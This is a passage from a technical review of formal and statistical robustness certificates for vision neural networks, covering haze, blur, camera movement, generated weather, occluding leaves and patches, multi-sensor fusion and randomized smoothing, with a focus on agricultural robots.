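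The first case study used six networks that recognise seven speed-limit signs in 32 × 32 pixel images. The most accurate network on clear images, at 98.8 per cent, became less accurate than the next best once ε exceeded about 0.7. Marabou checked the two smallest networks on 30 images. For one sign, both networks failed at an L-infinity radius of 0.002, yet one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network with the smaller L-infinity radius withstood more haze. A manufacturer who chose a network by its norm-ball certificates could therefore pick the one less robust to haze.

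Testing and proof gave the same limit on all 30 traffic signs, but they differed on a CIFAR-10 image of a truck. Testing put the first failure at a haze level of 0.365, while Marabou found one at 0.0723, where the network classified the truck as "automobile". By 0.18 the network classified it as "truck" again. The binary search tried 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 before converging on 0.365, so it never tested the range in which thin haze causes an error.

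Paterson and colleagues assume that haze affects the whole image equally, and they note that realistic haze requires more complex models. Outdoors, the effect grows with distance. The standard physical formula is

pixel = J exp(−bd) + A(1 − exp(−bd)),

where J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the airlight (the light that the haze itself scatters towards the camera), d is the distance in metres, and b is the density of the haze per metre.

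Suppose a dark leaf has J = 0.2, the airlight is A = 0.9, and b is at most 0.05. When b = 0.05, haze raises the leaf's pixel value to about 0.48 at 10 m, where exp(−0.5) is 0.61, and to about 0.81 at 40 m, where exp(−2) is 0.14. The uniform formula matches the near leaf at ε = 0.39 and the far leaf at ε = 0.86, so no single ε matches both. With ε = 0.39 everywhere, the far leaf would be too dark by 0.33, or 84 grey levels on an 8-bit scale.

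The error from treating haze as uniform matters most at the far end of the rows, where a steering network must find the vanishing point. If the soil between the plants has J = 0.5, leaf and soil differ by 0.3 in clear air. In the haze they differ by 0.18 at 10 m and by 0.04, about ten grey levels, at 40 m. A certificate for uniform haze up to ε = 0.39 does not cover images in which the near plants remain clear while the distant ones almost disappear.

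With a known distance for every pixel, b can replace ε as the single parameter. The exponential is not linear in b, so the verifier must bound it. A straight line from 0.2 at b = 0 to 0.81 at b = 0.05 is off by up to about 0.14 for the leaf at 40 m. If the verifier splits the range of b into ten parts, the error falls below one grey level. The difficulty is getting accurate distances, because a depth sensor is least reliable at the edges of leaves, where the distance jumps from one plant to the next. Dust is even harder to handle, because a plume behind a tractor has a different density along every line of sight.

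### Brightness and contrast at an airport

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) analysed an Airbus prototype that classifies objects near a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The data was outdoor video from 400 flights over two years. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs, takes 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images, and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

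For brightness, the extra layer takes all the pixels plus one more input, b, which it adds to every pixel. The pixel inputs can also vary within an L-infinity ball, so a single query can combine brightness with noise. Contrast can't be combined with noise this way because it multiplies each pixel by an unknown factor, and the product is not linear if the pixel is also unknown. The researchers therefore built a separate network for each image and tested contrast alone.

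If the label stays the same under every brightness change up to 0.2, it also stays the same under every change up to 0.1. Deductions like this made about 59 per cent of the queries for brightness and noise unnecessary. The analysis of 48 images still exceeded its time limit, leaving 1,097 images for those two changes.

| Change | Size | Counterexample found | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
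| Brightness | ±0.1 | 24 | 1,073 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.5 | 139 | 958 | 0 |
| Noise (L-infinity) | 0.05 | 325 | 235 | 537 |
| Noise (L-infinity) | 0.1 | 829 | 14 | 254 |
| Contrast | ±10% | 42 | 1,103 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±50% | 306 | 839 | 0 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes, which they find somewhat reassuring because outdoor operating conditions are hard to predict. Part of this result follows from the definitions. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 already includes adding up to 0.1 to every pixel. It also includes a 10 per cent contrast change around their mean value of 0.2585, which changes no pixel by more than 0.074. Noise of that size therefore could not have produced fewer counterexamples. The size of the gap, 24 images against 829, is more informative, as is the verifier settling every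 brightness query but leaving hundreds of noise queries open.

A brightness range of ±0.5 would cover most passing clouds over a field. It would not cover low sun, which saturates part of the image and leaves the rest dark, or sun and shade under a canopy, where one pixel brightens as its neighbour darkens. The brightness formula shifts all pixels together and has no cut-off at 1, where a real sensor saturates.

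### Blur from a shaking camera

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make each weight a linear function of the blur strength z. The centre weight is 1 at z = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, and the kernel produces the full blur at z = 1. For motion along a 45° diagonal over three pixels, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, the two diagonal neighbours each get z/3, and all others get 0.

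If a pixel has the value 0.2 and its diagonal neighbours have 0.8 and 0.5, the new value is

0.2(1 − 2z/3) + (0.8 + 0.5)z/3 = 0.2 + 0.3z.

For any fixed image I, the result is linear in z, because applying a kernel K = Az + B gives (I∗A)z + I∗B, where ∗ stands for the weighted sums. Standard software can compute I∗A and I∗B once for use as the weights of the extra layer.

Brückner and Lomuscio tested ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it labelled correctly. The table gives the number of images for which they proved that the label stays the same at every strength from 0 to 1.

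| Kernel width in pixels | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion 0° | Motion 45° | Motion 90° | Motion 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| 7 | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

The verifier found a counterexample for all the remaining images and never ran out of time. The average time per image ranged from about 75 to 300 seconds. On the norm-ball benchmarks, by contrast, α,β-CROWN left many problems undecided, even though the networks were much smaller.

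Much of this success comes from the single parameter, as a comparison with an older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed shows. The older method replaces each pixel with the range between the smallest and largest values nearby, which covers every kernel of a given width with weights from 0 to 1. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it on four sets of networks, it verified nothing, even at a width of three pixels. The method allows the kernel to differ at every pixel, which doesn't happen in real camera blur.

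The new method covers an unusual blur between its end points, though. At half strength, the nine-pixel motion kernel gives the centre a weight of 0.56 and each of the other eight pixels 0.06, so the result looks like a sharp image with a faint smear over it. A camera that moved half as far would produce a shorter, even smear, with five weights of 0.2. The theorem allows several parameters, so a single query could mix the kernels for three, five, seven and nine pixels, but the experiments varied only one parameter at a time.

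Short blur kernels may be enough for a field robot. If a 320-pixel-wide image spans 60 degrees, a bump turns the camera at 50 degrees per second, and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the image smears by about 2.4 pixels. A single kernel for the whole image cannot reproduce the blur from forward motion, which smears a leaf beside the lens much more than the plants at the end of the row.

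### From camera pose to pixel value

Camera movement is harder to encode than haze or blur because each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original image. Earlier proofs covered shifts, rotations and scaling within the image plane. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended them to camera movement in three dimensions.

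A homography is the mapping between two photographs of the same flat surface. It depends on the camera's rotation R and displacement t, on the direction n at right angles to the surface, on the distance d to the surface, and on a matrix K that describes the camera:

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

To find the value of a pixel in the new image, the method applies the inverse of H to the pixel's position, which gives a position in the original image. That position usually lies between pixels, so the method interpolates between the four nearest.

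For a turn to the side by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u takes its value from column

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),

where x_c is the middle column and f is the focal length in pixels. For a 320-pixel-wide image that spans 60 degrees, f is 277. A turn of 1 degree moves the source position by 4.8 pixels in the middle of the image and by 6.5 at the edge. If a narrow dark stalk stands against a bright background, a pixel can go from bright to dark and back within that one degree.

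Each pixel's value is therefore an irregular curve over the range of angles, and the verifier requires straight lines above and below it. The method, adapted from earlier work by Batten and colleagues, finds the lower line in two stages. It first computes the curve at sample angles and fits a line as close beneath those points as possible. This line is not yet a sound bound, because the curve may dip below it between the samples.

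The second stage, Lipschitz optimisation, finds how far the curve can dip below the line. Let v be the height of the line above the curve, so a positive v is a violation, and let L be the steepest slope that v can have. On an interval of width w, v cannot exceed the average of its two end values plus Lw/2. If v is 0 and 0.01 at the ends of an interval 0.1 degrees wide, and L is 0.5 per degree, then v is at most 0.005 + 0.025 = 0.03 anywhere inside. The algorithm halves the intervals where this ceiling is too high and stops when it has found the largest violation to within a set tolerance. It then lowers the line by that amount plus the tolerance, which makes the line a sound lower bound.

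Durand and colleagues use two such lines below each curve and two above it, and they derive L from the formula for u₀ and the steepest change between neighbouring pixels. They adapted the verifier VENUS to accept the resulting bounds. The older program handles only changes within the image plane, so they compared their method with it on plain rotations, not on the new three-dimensional movements. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 image took 99 seconds instead of 910, a reduction of 89 per cent. At 20 degrees the reduction was 40 per cent, and the bounds were up to 7 per cent tighter.

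The researchers tried to certify networks from the VNN-COMP contest on 100 images from each of three datasets. The images come without camera data, so the researchers had to assume a focal length.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
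| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

On the digits, the certified share fell sharply as the yaw angle grew, from 76 per cent at 1 degree to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Some of the fragility comes from the edge of the picture, where turning the camera brings in parts of the scene that the original image does not contain and the method has to fill the gap. For yaw up to 2.5 degrees, 34 per cent of CIFAR-10 images were certified when the gap was filled with black, and 42 per cent when it was filled with a mirror image of the border.

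The case study concerned a network that reports whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Only 16 per cent of test images were certifiable for camera movements of 10 cm, and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. The developers had trained the network without any robustness objective. Durand and colleagues take these figures as evidence of limited robustness. This is plausible, but the network may still be robust on an image that could not be certified, because the lines around each curve also allow images that no camera movement would produce, and these can make certification fail.

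### Why crop rows break the flat-scene assumption

The homography formula holds for any scene, flat or not, if the camera only rotates about its optical centre, because t is then zero and the term with n and d disappears. A crop-row robot that rolls and pitches on rough soil comes close to this case, so the method could produce useful certificates for small rotations.

For a steering network, the property P would have to change with the angle. A turn of 2 degrees changes the true heading by 2 degrees, so the certificate should require the output to follow the turn within a tolerance. This condition is still linear in the angle and the output, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

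But real bumps also displace the camera. If the camera sits 0.3 m ahead of the axle, a pitch of 5 degrees raises or lowers it by 2.6 cm. With a focal length of 277 pixels, that displacement shifts a leaf 0.3 m from the lens by about 24 pixels, as much as the rotation itself does, but shifts a plant 3 m away by only 2.4 pixels. Durand and colleagues explicitly neglect this dependence on distance, called parallax.

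The formula needs a flat surface to handle any displacement of the camera. In a crop row the only candidate is the soil, so the formula treats the plants as if they were painted on the ground. If the camera is 0.3 m above the soil and a point on a stalk is 0.2 m up and 0.5 m ahead, the line from the camera through that point meets the soil 1.5 m ahead. When the robot moves 5 cm sideways, the point shifts by 28 pixels, but the formula shifts it by 9. For a leaf higher than the camera, the line never meets the soil ahead, and the formula moves the leaf in the wrong direction.

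A better formula for the plane cannot correct the error caused by obstruction. When the stalk shifts by 28 pixels, plants 5 m behind it shift by about 3, so a strip about 25 pixels wide comes into view. The original image contains no information about that strip, so a certificate based on that image alone would have to allow for anything that might be there. Certificates that use a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene do not assume a flat surface, but existing ones rely on random sampling.

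The flat model fits a weed sprayer much better. Suppose the sprayer's camera looks straight down from 1 m and moves sideways by 5 cm. In the image, the soil shifts by 13.9 pixels and the top of a 2 cm seedling by 14.1, so the flat model is almost exact. For plants 30 cm tall, the difference grows to 6 pixels. A certificate that is sound for practical purposes in May could therefore be misleading by July, when the plants are taller.

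### Weather from a generative model

Nobody has a short formula for rain on a lens or fog drifting between trees, but a generative model can be used instead. This is a network G that produces images from a short list of numbers z, called a code. An engineer trains G to turn a clear image x into foggy versions, feeds its output to the vision network f, and verifies the combination f(G(x, z)) over a range of codes.

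Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained such models for several changes and defined the perturbation set as every image that G produces from a code of size at most δ. Their generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Straight lines enclose the sigmoid only loosely, which can produce false counterexamples. When this happens, their program adds a bent line that touches the curve and excludes the false counterexample, then repeats the check.

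They applied the method to the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that a small classifier labelled correctly, with 20 minutes per image. For fog, they certified 84 images at δ = 0.1, 64 at δ = 0.2 and 11 at δ = 0.5. The corresponding numbers for brightness were 97, 96 and 86. A given δ does not correspond to a fixed density of fog, because the model rescales the code for each image. The "real-world" in the title describes the aim more than the data, because the training fog was computer-generated.

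*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) covers conditions closer to those a vehicle encounters. Its framework, GCERT, trains the generator so that moving along a straight line of codes gradually changes the image in one way, such as increasing the rain. If the generator contains only ReLUs and linear operations, it maps that line to a chain of straight segments, which a verifier can analyze exactly. The weather generator learns from two separate sets of photographs, such as sunny and rainy ones, which need not show the same places.

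The team tested a network that predicts a steering angle from dashboard-camera images of 256 × 128 pixels, which have a little under half as many values as a CropFollow image. To make verification scale, they used a faster, incomplete verifier, which certified the following shares of 500 images.

| Weather | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

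Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce. A generator trained on sea fog over roads may never produce the brown dust behind a combine harvester, so the steering network could pass for every foggy image and still fail in dust. Wu and colleagues state that the quality of the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, and Yuan and colleagues call changes missing from the training data a general threat.

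In GCERT's own evaluation, the average width of its pixel ranges for digits rotated by up to 30 degrees was 0.075, compared with 0.120 for DeepG, which bounds the true rotations. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to greater precision, but the two methods bound different sets, and a generator that failed to draw some of the rotated digits would also have narrower ranges. The team checked that generated rotations, shifts and changes of size stayed within the expected limits, and all 10,000 checks for each passed. They could not do the same for weather because there were no correct images to compare with.

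Wu and colleagues reply that a mismatch between a formal description and reality is common throughout formal verification, and that a failed proof is still useful because it yields a counterexample that a person can look at. If the image shows believable fog, the classifier needs work, and if it shows nonsense, the generator does. Yuan and colleagues add that no verification tool guarantees properties it did not check, and that a user can extend the generator to a new kind of change by adding photographs. In their experience, a few dozen are enough.

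These replies work well when a proof fails, but a successful proof gives the engineer no counterexample to inspect, so nothing reveals that the generator omits dust. Omissions are easier to find in a formula. Anyone who reads the uniform-haze model can see that it has no term for distance, whereas a generator's omissions are spread over millions of weights.

An engineer can partly measure the gap between generated and real images. Earlier work by Wong and Kolter, on which Wu and colleagues build, showed that under favourable training conditions a generator can usually come within a small distance β of a real altered image. The engineer could photograph a scene in clear air and in fog, search for the generator code that best reproduces the foggy picture, and record the remaining distance. Adding a norm ball of that radius around every generated image would then bring the real one into the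 perturbation set, provided the ball is small enough for the verifier to handle.

In a field, the remaining distance may be large simply because the leaves will have moved between the two photographs. Yuan and colleagues avoid the need for matching pairs by training on separate collections, but then there is no matching picture to check the generated fog against.

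## Proofs for hidden parts of the image

A leaf in front of the lens replaces part of the image, whereas haze and blur alter the light from the scene. A certificate for partly hidden images has to hold wherever the leaf is and, ideally, whatever it looks like.

### A rectangle at any position

The usual perturbation set contains every image made by changing only the pixels inside a w × h rectangle placed anywhere on x. The new pixels may all have a single colour, differ from the originals by at most ε, or take arbitrary values. Researchers call a rectangle with arbitrary values a patch, and a printed sticker on a road sign is an example.

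Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, convert the rectangle into extra layers in front of the network, as others did for blur, and pass the combination to the verifier Marabou. The layers take the rectangle's position (a, b), its size and its colour μ as inputs. For each column i of the image they compute

cᵢ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i − (a + w − 1))),

which is 1 if the rectangle covers the column and 0 if the column lies at least a full pixel outside. Rows get a value rⱼ in the same way. The pixel's coverage is then s = ReLU(cᵢ + rⱼ − 1), and its value changes from p to p + s(μ − p).

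Because a and b can be any real numbers, a proof covers positions between pixels. If a black one-pixel rectangle lies exactly on a pixel of value 0.6, that pixel becomes 0. If the rectangle moves down by half a pixel, s is 0.5 for this pixel and for the one below, so their values drop from 0.6 and 0.72 to 0.3 and 0.36. OccRob also divides the range of positions into smaller parts and checks the most likely wrong labels first.

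The team tested fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs. The table gives results for two medium-sized networks when each pixel inside a rectangle may change separately by up to ε.

| Rectangle | ε | Digits proved (of 30) | Traffic signs proved (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 28 | 13 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.40 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.05 | 25 | 12 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.20 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.40 | 8 | 2 |

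A proof took between 104 and 340 seconds on average. The larger rectangle covers only about 3 per cent of a digit image, so the low figures in the last row are due more to the networks' fragility than to the difficulty of the test.

The proofs in the table may also have a small gap. If the rectangle lies between pixels, the change to a pixel is its coverage s times the chosen change δ. Marabou cannot multiply two unknowns, so the program uses ReLU(s + δ − 1) instead. With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the product is 0.05 but the substitute gives 0, so the check can miss slight changes along the rectangle's edge.

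For some networks, verification is much easier when the rectangle has a single colour. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies networks whose neurons return only +1 or −1. It shows that verification is NP-complete if the rectangle can contain arbitrary values, but takes polynomial time if it has one colour. This is because each first-layer neuron switches at most once as the colour goes from dark to bright, and later layers add no switching points. If the first layer has 500 neurons, testing 501 colours at each position is enough. A 5 × 5 rectangle has 784 whole-pixel positions on a 32 × 32 image, so a complete check takes about 393,000 runs of a small network. Guo and colleagues state that even the single-colour problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but they show only that it is a special case of a hard problem,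 and such cases can be easy.

Plants rarely hide just one rectangle. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the image into small groups of pixels and let any k groups change, each by an L2 distance of at most ε. To avoid trying every combination, they replace this condition with a single limit on the sum over all groups,

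Σ ‖x′_g − x_g‖ ≤ kε,

where x_g is the part of the image in group g. Every image in the original set meets this limit, so the proof remains sound.

On a digit network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, they verified 91 of 100 images against one chosen wrong label when one group of four pixels could change, and 80 when ten groups could. Earlier verifiers verified at most 70, but they let every pixel change, so the comparison favours the new method. Scattered groups of pixels resemble foliage better than a rectangle does, but the permitted change is tiny. With ε = 0.1, four pixels can change by 0.05 each, while a dark leaf against a bright sky changes them by ten times as much.

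### Votes from narrow bands

A designer can also build the classifier so that a patch can affect only part of the evidence. In column ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, the network classifies one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, and each result counts as a vote. One band starts at each column, wrapping around at the image's edge, and the label with the most votes becomes the final prediction.

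A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + k − 1 bands of width k. For an image 224 pixels wide, with m = 32 and k = 19, that is 50 of the 224 bands. Each changed vote can move from the leading label to the runner-up, so 50 changes can reduce the lead by 100. A lead of more than 100 votes therefore certifies the label whatever the patch contains. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 163.

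This is simple to compute, but a band 19 pixels wide shows little of the scene. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method classified 44.4 per cent of the images correctly and certified 14.0 per cent against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

The formula does not depend on the patch's height, so the certificate also covers an upright stalk that spans the full height of the image. Two stalks, each 32 pixels wide, can change 100 votes, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 200 out of 224. Three can change 150, and then no lead is large enough. Even six blades of grass, each one pixel wide and at least 19 columns apart, touch 114 bands, which is more than half. A single leaf that arches across the whole width of the image touches every band.

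A steering network could use the median of the 224 estimates instead of a vote. If 50 of them change arbitrarily, the median (the 112th smallest value) stays between the original 62nd and 162nd smallest values, which gives a certified interval for the heading. But a narrow band may not contain enough of both rows to estimate a heading.

### Masks that remove the patch

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, works with any image classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that wherever the patch lies, at least one mask hides it completely:

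1. Classify one copy of the image for each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each copy with a minority label and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The label is certified if the classifier is correct on the clean image under every pair of masks. The copy in which the first mask hides the patch is identical to a masked clean image, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A copy with a wrong minority label fails the test in step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label.

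According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent for a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. On a 224 × 224 image, the patch is about 32 × 32 pixels. For a patch of this size, a six-by-six grid needs masks of 64 × 64 pixels, and certification takes 666 runs of the classifier, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

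CertMask is meant to avoid the second round by hiding each possible patch with exactly k masks. If the labels disagree and one label has exactly k votes, the rule returns that label, and otherwise it returns the majority label. With k = 6, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet for the same patch size and type of network. But the rule does not guarantee the correct label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, a seventh leaves a thin edge of it exposed and also gives the correct label, and all the other copies agree on a wrong one. No label has exactly six votes, so the rule returns the wrong label, which has the majority. Until somebody repairs the rule, the 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser is the safer figure. The single round also takes a lot of computation, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks at these settings.

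Masks can also hide what the network must recognise. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of traffic signs with ordinary classifiers, because one mask can cover the small symbol in the middle. Saxena and Verma then trained the classifier on images with random pairs of masks, placed more often over the centre. This raised certified accuracy from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The problem is harder for weed seedlings, because a 64-pixel mask can completely cover a seedling 40 pixels across.

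Farm images usually contain several plants. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that return several labels for one image, such as "maize" and "thistle", but it does not locate the plants. For detectors, ObjectSeeker makes many copies of the image, each with everything on one side of a different line blanked out, and adds the boxes found in these copies to those from the full image. Like the property in the YOLO benchmark, its guarantee covers missed objects but not extra boxes on crop plants. A certificate for a detector must also account for how its boxes are matched to objects (*LipSSD*, 2026).

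Demasked smoothing labels pixels by hiding parts of the image, filling the gaps with a generative network, and taking a vote at each pixel. The fill can help an ordinary network label the visible parts, but the generated pixels are only a guess at what the mask hides. On rough ground, the generative network might well replace a hidden rock with grass.

### Leaves instead of stickers

Patch certificates come from computer security, but in some ways they suit foliage well. They hold for every position of the patch, so there is no need to model how a leaf swings. Because the patch can contain arbitrary values, they also cover leaves that are partly transparent or have bright spots of sun, whereas a single-colour rectangle excludes both. The image blends that Luo and colleagues used for keypoints can also represent a translucent object, but only in positions the engineer has chosen.

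The size limit is reasonable for some leaves. With CropFollow's 320-pixel image and a focal length of 277 pixels, a leaf 5 cm wide and 0.3 m from the lens is 46 pixels wide. That is 14 per cent of the image width, the same share as a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. At 0.1 m the leaf is 139 pixels wide, or 43 per cent. Corn leaves are also much longer than they are wide, so a square large enough to contain one may cover most of the image. The rectangle would also have to include the blurred edge around a close leaf and any shadow it casts.

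The number of leaves is a greater obstacle. Double masking can handle three leaves if each single mask becomes a set of three. With 36 masks there are 7,140 such sets and about 25 million pairs of sets. The six masks in a pair, each 64 × 64 pixels, can hide up to 49 per cent of a 224 × 224 image. A network would have to recognise the scene under every pair, including those that leave only about half the image visible.

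PatchCleanser's certificate also starts from a clean image, to which an attacker then adds a patch. A robot in a corn row never sees the row without its leaves, so its certificate would have to start from an image with the leaf already in it. *MRCert* (2026) presents a masking method that certifies a recovered label for images that already contain a patch. This is closer to what a robot needs, although it still concerns adversarial patches.

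Whether the output should stay the same depends on what the leaf hides. If half a thistle or most of a row is still visible, it is sensible to require the same output, and the methods above apply within their limits on the size and number of hidden parts.

If the leaf hides the whole thistle, requiring an unchanged label makes no sense. A leaf with a thistle behind it and the same leaf with bare soil behind it can produce identical images, so a network will return the same output for both. No certificate can then guarantee "weed" for one scene and "no weed" for the other. Because the requirement would reward a network for guessing, the property P should instead allow an answer such as "not visible". The machine also needs a safe response to that answer. A sprayer, for example, could look again from the next position.

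Other plants can also add false evidence. A leaf may look like part of a weed, and the neighbouring row looks like the robot's own row where that row has a gap. A proof that allows arbitrary values inside a rectangular patch covers these cases if all the misleading plants fit inside the patch, but a neighbouring row does not fit because it runs through a large part of the image.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) provides a certificate that allows for clutter in the image, but the target must be a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or a runway marking. The method divides the possible camera poses into cells. For each cell, it computes every pixel the target could occupy, blanks out the rest of the image, and checks the remaining pixels for the target. If the clutter in those pixels stays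 below a set limit, the method returns one or more candidate poses, at least one of which is within a stated distance of the true pose.

A set of candidates suits crop rows because it could include both the robot's own row and the neighbouring one. But the method's assumptions suit plants badly. The target must be fully visible, the guarantee doesn't cover a large object in front of it, and the method needs an exact outline, which nobody knows in advance for a corn plant. The bounds are also wide. For a road sign at 0.35 to 1.5 m, without clutter, the certified position error is 434 mm, nearly three times the planting robot's clearance between its rows.

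### Other views, later frames and other sensors

A machine can use several cameras to see past a leaf that blocks one of them. If two cameras are mounted 0.3 m apart, a leaf 0.3 m away shifts by 277 pixels between their images, while a plant 3 m away shifts by only 28, so a leaf that hides the row from one camera will often leave it visible to the other. If one of three cameras is blocked, the median of their heading estimates always lies between the estimates of the two unblocked cameras, whatever the third returns. This guarantee needs no neural network verifier, but it does need evidence that leaves seldom block two cameras at once, which only field observations can provide.

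Considering the robot's motion over time also helps. At 0.5 m per second, a robot passes a leaf 0.3 m ahead in 0.6 seconds. If its heading is off by 3 degrees, it drifts 1.6 cm sideways over that distance and would use up a 15 cm clearance only after 2.9 m. Earlier frames can also help tell the rows apart, because a robot cannot move 0.75 m sideways in a thirtieth of a second. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest combining their candidate poses with a prediction from the vehicle's motion in this way, but leave the analysis over several frames for future work.

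*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives certified bounds for networks that detect the car ahead with a camera, with lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), or with both. The team used simulated street scenes in which the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees or its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. For turns, the method runs the network on 1,000 noisy copies of the sensor data at each 0.1-degree step and bounds how far the median output can move between steps. The bounds hold with 95 per cent confidence, given an assumption about the changes between steps that the team checked only by experiment.

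The table gives the certified share of 62 scenes for each type of movement. "Detected" means a confidence score of at least 0.8, and "located" means the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than half.

| Network | Sensors | Turn: detected | Turn: located | Distance: detected | Distance: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
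| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs has a useful certificate in every column, which supports the case for a second sensor. FocalsConv also uses both sensors but has no certificate for changing distance. Combining sensors can also weaken a certificate: for turns of up to 20 degrees, lidar alone located the car in 100 per cent of scenes and CLOCs in 69.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between CLOCs and FocalsConv partly to how each merges the data.

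These tests moved the car but did not hide it. A leaf close to the lens would also block the laser pulses of a lidar mounted beside the camera, so the two sensors would tend to fail together. Radar penetrates thin vegetation better, but a network may still give the camera too much weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested attacks on combined camera and radar systems and found that they were highly sensitive to changes in the camera image, while the radar attacks it tried had only a limited effect. It recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking whether the sensors agree, but it offers no certificate for this design.

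## Certificates estimated by random sampling

Unlike bound propagation, sampling methods only need to run the network, so they work with networks of any size and design. They feed the network many randomly altered copies of an image and use statistics to bound its behaviour on untested images. This leaves a small, stated probability that a certificate is false.

### From votes to a certified radius

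Randomized smoothing turns a network f into a new classifier g that works by majority vote. For an image x, g(x) is the label that f returns most often when each value in x receives independent random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far such a vote holds. Suppose f returns the winning label for a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than a half. Then g returns the same label for every image within an L2 distance of

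R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

In the proof, the network that loses the most votes when the image moves by a distance D is a classifier whose two labels meet at a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement. Its winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the share from 0.9 to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to a half. Any other network that starts with the same share keeps at least as many votes, so the theorem needs no assumptions about f.

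Since nobody can run all possible noisy copies, p has to come from a sample:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the bound is above a half, return the label and the radius R. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label.

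About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.9. With only 100 copies in the second step, at least 99 would have to agree for the same bound. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 1.5σ with 100.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had the only certification method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. They tested it on 500 of them and reported the best noise level for each radius.

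| L2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
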